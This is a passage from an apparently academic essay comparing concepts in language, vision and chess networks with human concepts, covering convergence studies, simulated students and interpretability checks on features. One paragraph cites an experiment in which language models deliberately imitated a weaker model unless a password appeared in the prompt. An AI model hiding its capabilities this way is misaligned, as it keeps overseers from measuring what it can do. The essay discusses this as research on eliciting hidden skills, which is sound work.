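With 1,024 image-caption pairs and k = 10, an image model and a language model scored 0.135 on average, compared with about 0.01 for random lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, and the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a photo of a car may have only a few other cars to match, so both models pick them. In a large one, the image model can pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

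Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs so that no real correspondence remained between the models' representations. Larger networks still tended to score as more similar on many measures. After a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models' representations still partly matched in which items were neighbours. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that stronger language models align more closely with an image model if the captions are informative. Even then, the best language-image pairs they tested scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such disagreements between studies to their different criteria, because two models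 can match in which items are neighbours but differ in the distances between items.

None of this shows where the shared structure comes from. People wrote the captions, and people also chose what to photograph.

Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used the activations of more than 40 language models to group 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The groups matched human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method based on which words occur near each other, scored nearly as high. But the models matched people poorly on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was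 below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more than people do. They score a grouping by

L = I + β × D,

where I is the number of bits the group tells us about which item is meant, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets the balance between them. Lower scores count as more efficient, and the models' groups scored lower than people's categories. This is weak evidence of a difference in thinking, because the method that formed the models' groups, k-means, searches for groups with a small D. People's categories would probably have scored worse whatever the models had learned.

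Language models' concepts look more human-like when their activations are read in a different way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model dozens of definitions with the matching words, then a new definition, and recorded its activations as it worked out the word. Similarities between these activations correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word representations. Given three objects, the model also picked the same odd one out as people did 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Shani and colleagues had instead compared the representation of "robin" directly with that of "bird", so part of the disagreement may come from how each team looked for the concepts.

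For abstract words the match is much worse, even in what the models write. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list associations for 293 nouns such as "justice", then counted how often each noun drew sensory, emotional, social or purely verbal ones. The best model's counts correlated with people's at 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

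Human data therefore seem to make broad human categories easy to find in a model, but finer structure much less so. The kind of human data also matters. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares image networks that had the same design, pictures and random starting weights but learned different targets, both of which came from people. Networks that learned to reproduce a language model's encodings matched people's similarity judgments better than networks that learned category labels. According to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, image models lacked the layered structure of human categories until researchers trained them further on similarity judgments.

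Chess probably understates how much human data shape what models represent. Any strong player has to take account of pins because they follow from the rules, but no rule forces a learner to have a concept of justice or to treat robins as more typical birds than penguins. The human contribution is easier to isolate in chess, though, because self-play networks serve as a control, and nobody can train a language model on text free of human influence.

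### What a simulated novice knows

Maia-2's low skill settings suggest that a network can imitate a weak player while encoding more chess knowledge than that player has. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) expect the same of language models that simulate students, because a model can't "unknow" what it has learned. They call this the competence paradox.

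Language models playing a less knowledgeable person, however, often fail even to leave out facts that person wouldn't know. In an example from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. In every conversation, the pupil departed at least once from its assigned knowledge. In 67 percent of the departures in a subtraction exercise, the pupil showed more knowledge of the mathematics than it was assigned.

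They then replayed the moments where this had happened. The model behind the original subtraction pupils went wrong again in 62 percent of cases when asked only the teacher's last question, and in 88 percent when the original conversation was included. Some of that gap is expected, since every case came from a conversation in which the model had already gone wrong. The figure was 70 percent when the model generated the pupil's side of the conversation again. Telling GPT-5.5 to reason harder made it slightly worse at staying in character during conversations.

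Simulated students also give up their mistakes too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models with feedback that addressed the student's misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, and generic feedback. The simulated students changed their answers at similarly high rates in all three cases. A student who really held the misconception should respond mainly to feedback that addresses it.

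Simulated students also rarely make the same mistakes as real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) compared the two at the same points in online mathematics lessons. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1, simply instructed to act as a student, made the same error 2.2 percent of the time. A much smaller model trained on real students' replies did so 8.2 percent of the time. The real students might not have repeated their own errors if asked again, so the highest achievable rate is unknown, but it is presumably well above 8 percent.

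A model can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates different lines of reasoning that lead to one wrong answer. For instance, a pupil who gets 45 for 52 − 17 may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or may have borrowed a ten correctly but forgotten to take it away from the 5. A second problem, 52 − 19, can distinguish these errors, because the first gives 47 and the second gives 43. A simulator trained only to reproduce common answers could give 45 without following either procedure, just as a chess network could predict a blunder without representing why people make it.

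Yuan and colleagues therefore want designers to specify what a simulated student knows, which misconceptions it has and how these change with teaching. The simulated student should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, make the same kind of mistake on equivalent problems, and otherwise perform at its assumed level. This standard is stricter than matching answers. The aim in *PS²* (2026), for example, is for simulated responses to resemble those of real students at the same level, which a model could achieve while knowing far more than those students.

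How much this matters for teaching depends on the model's role. As Jiao and colleagues point out, a tutor should keep its expert knowledge while adapting its explanations to the learner. A simulated student, used for example to test whether a lesson works, also needs a real student's gaps in knowledge. If it already knows the material, even a bad lesson will seem to work. Simulated students can also be used to estimate how hard an exam question is, which is less demanding. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), they predicted difficulty well, although their most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47 percent of questions. Most of the models that were weaker at mathematics made better simulated students, as one would expect if it is easier to use a model that lacks knowledge than one that has to pretend to lack it.

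A model's weak performance in one role doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do. Jiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They also cite *LLMs are too smart to be average*, in which Guo, Shi and Li control a model's proficiency by guiding its choice of words as it writes. Jiao and colleagues warn that simulated novices may retain expert reasoning. Guiding word choice changes the model's output, but gives no reason to think that the model has lost the knowledge. Testers should therefore vary the instructions and try light retraining. They also need a comparison model that lacks the skill, because retraining might teach the skill instead of uncovering it.

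Like a language model, Maia-2 serves people of many skill levels with one set of weights. But Maia-2 learned its skill settings from millions of moves by players with known ratings, while a language model told to "act like a nine-year-old" has usually had no comparable training. Chess therefore shows that a model can convincingly imitate a weak player while holding knowledge that its moves don't reveal, but prompted language models often imitate less capable people unconvincingly.

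### When a feature deserves its name

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the feature the way people use the concept. Chlapanis and colleagues found features in Gemma, a family of open language models from Google, that follow people's ratings of how sensory or social a word is. Amplifying one made the model list more properties of that kind. When language models rated words directly on such scales, the best came close to people, with a correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89. But when they listed associations freely, they mentioned emotions and inner states much less than people did. A feature can therefore track a human concept and affect the output when amplified, even if the model uses it in different circumstances than people use the concept.

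A feature may also track something that merely accompanies the concept. People often find it easier to tell two things apart when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found a similar effect in language models, whose activations differ more than expected between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. The study attributes this to the extra digit in the written number, and the effect can occur without explicit knowledge of the category.

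Different checks rule out different mistakes:

| Possible mistake | Check | Result that supports the name |
|---|---|---|
| The network holds the information but doesn't use it | Change the feature's activity | Outputs that depend on the concept change, and others stay the same |
| The feature follows something that usually accompanies the concept | Use unfamiliar inputs in which the two come apart | The feature follows the concept |
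| Any similar disturbance would have the same effect | Change an equally active feature for something else in the same input | The effect is much smaller |
| The feature has nothing to do with human data | Train the same design without human data, or with different human data | The feature is absent or has a different effect |

The last check is necessary only for claims about where a feature came from. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it may still have a feature that represents pins well.

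*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a stricter test of whether a network follows a particular procedure. In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and has to decide whether they show the same relation. The proposed procedure checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Suppose the network is given two circles, then a square and a triangle, and correctly answers "different". A researcher replaces the activations thought to record the first result with those from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the network follows the procedure, both results are now "no match" and the answer should become "same".

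Researchers did not find the procedure when they matched the two results to groups of individual units, but they did after translating the activations into another set of coordinates. A network may therefore represent a concept even if no single unit does. However, a very flexible translation could make almost any procedure seem to fit, so the translation also has to work on new inputs.

Passing every check would show only that the network uses the concept, not that it uses it as people do. Testing that requires giving people the same altered inputs. If moving a piece removes a pin and both Maia-3 and club players change their move, the label "pin" is better supported than it would be by the network's response alone.

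These checks are easiest in chess. A program can verify that a piece is pinned, and researchers can often remove the pin by moving one piece. Rewriting a story so that only its justice changes is much harder. Chess networks also have one main output, the choice of move, and fewer features to search through. In a language model, the same feature may matter when the model rates a word but not when it tells a story, so a name that describes the feature accurately in one task may be wrong in another. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) gives a small example of such a failure. Language models asked for the antonym of "chair", which has none, tended to reply with an associated word such as "table".

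### Networks as a source of hypotheses about people

Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe language models as a "window" into human concepts, and *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* proposes a similar use for chess networks trained to imitate human players.

One good use of neural networks is to find out what a learner can do without some kind of experience. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that language models can help separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a study in which models matched human word ratings well in general but less well on sensory and motor scales. Similarly, AlphaZero shows what can be learned about chess without human games. In both cases, the network can show that a kind of experience isn't necessary for learning something,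 but people may still learn it through that experience.

Accurate prediction of human behaviour doesn't show that a model represents things as people do. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), several language models predicted how people complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", where common answers include "hive" and "swarm". The predictions correlated well with people's behaviour, but the models differed in how their predictions developed from layer to layer. Their internal representations were also starkly different, so they can't all represent words as people do. Agreement between models wouldn't show that they represent things as people do either, since the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested agreed with one another on a pattern that people don't share.

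The most promising hypotheses in chess would concern factors that affect which moves people play but not which move is best. Suppose researchers found a feature in Maia-3 that responds to a piece left undefended by the opponent's last move, but not to one that has been undefended for several moves. Suppose the feature also raises the score of moves that attack the piece. This would suggest that people notice new weaknesses more readily than old ones. A self-play network would gain little from this distinction, because both pieces are equally undefended.

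Psychologists could then show players the same board after two sequences of moves, one in which the bishop has just lost its defender and one in which that happened earlier. If players found the winning capture equally often in both, the hypothesis would be wrong, however clear the feature was. The network might instead have picked up a difference in which players reach such positions. If players found the capture more often when the bishop had just lost its defender, psychologists would have used the network to find an effect in people that they could then study without it.

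Chess suits this kind of work because researchers can create positions that no player or network has seen and compare the results with players' ratings. A language model's training data, by contrast, may include reports of the experiments that psychologists want to repeat on it. But text also contains people's explanations of what they noticed and why they acted, which a record of moves lacks. Researchers may therefore be able to use language models, but not Maia, to form hypotheses about people's conscious reasons.
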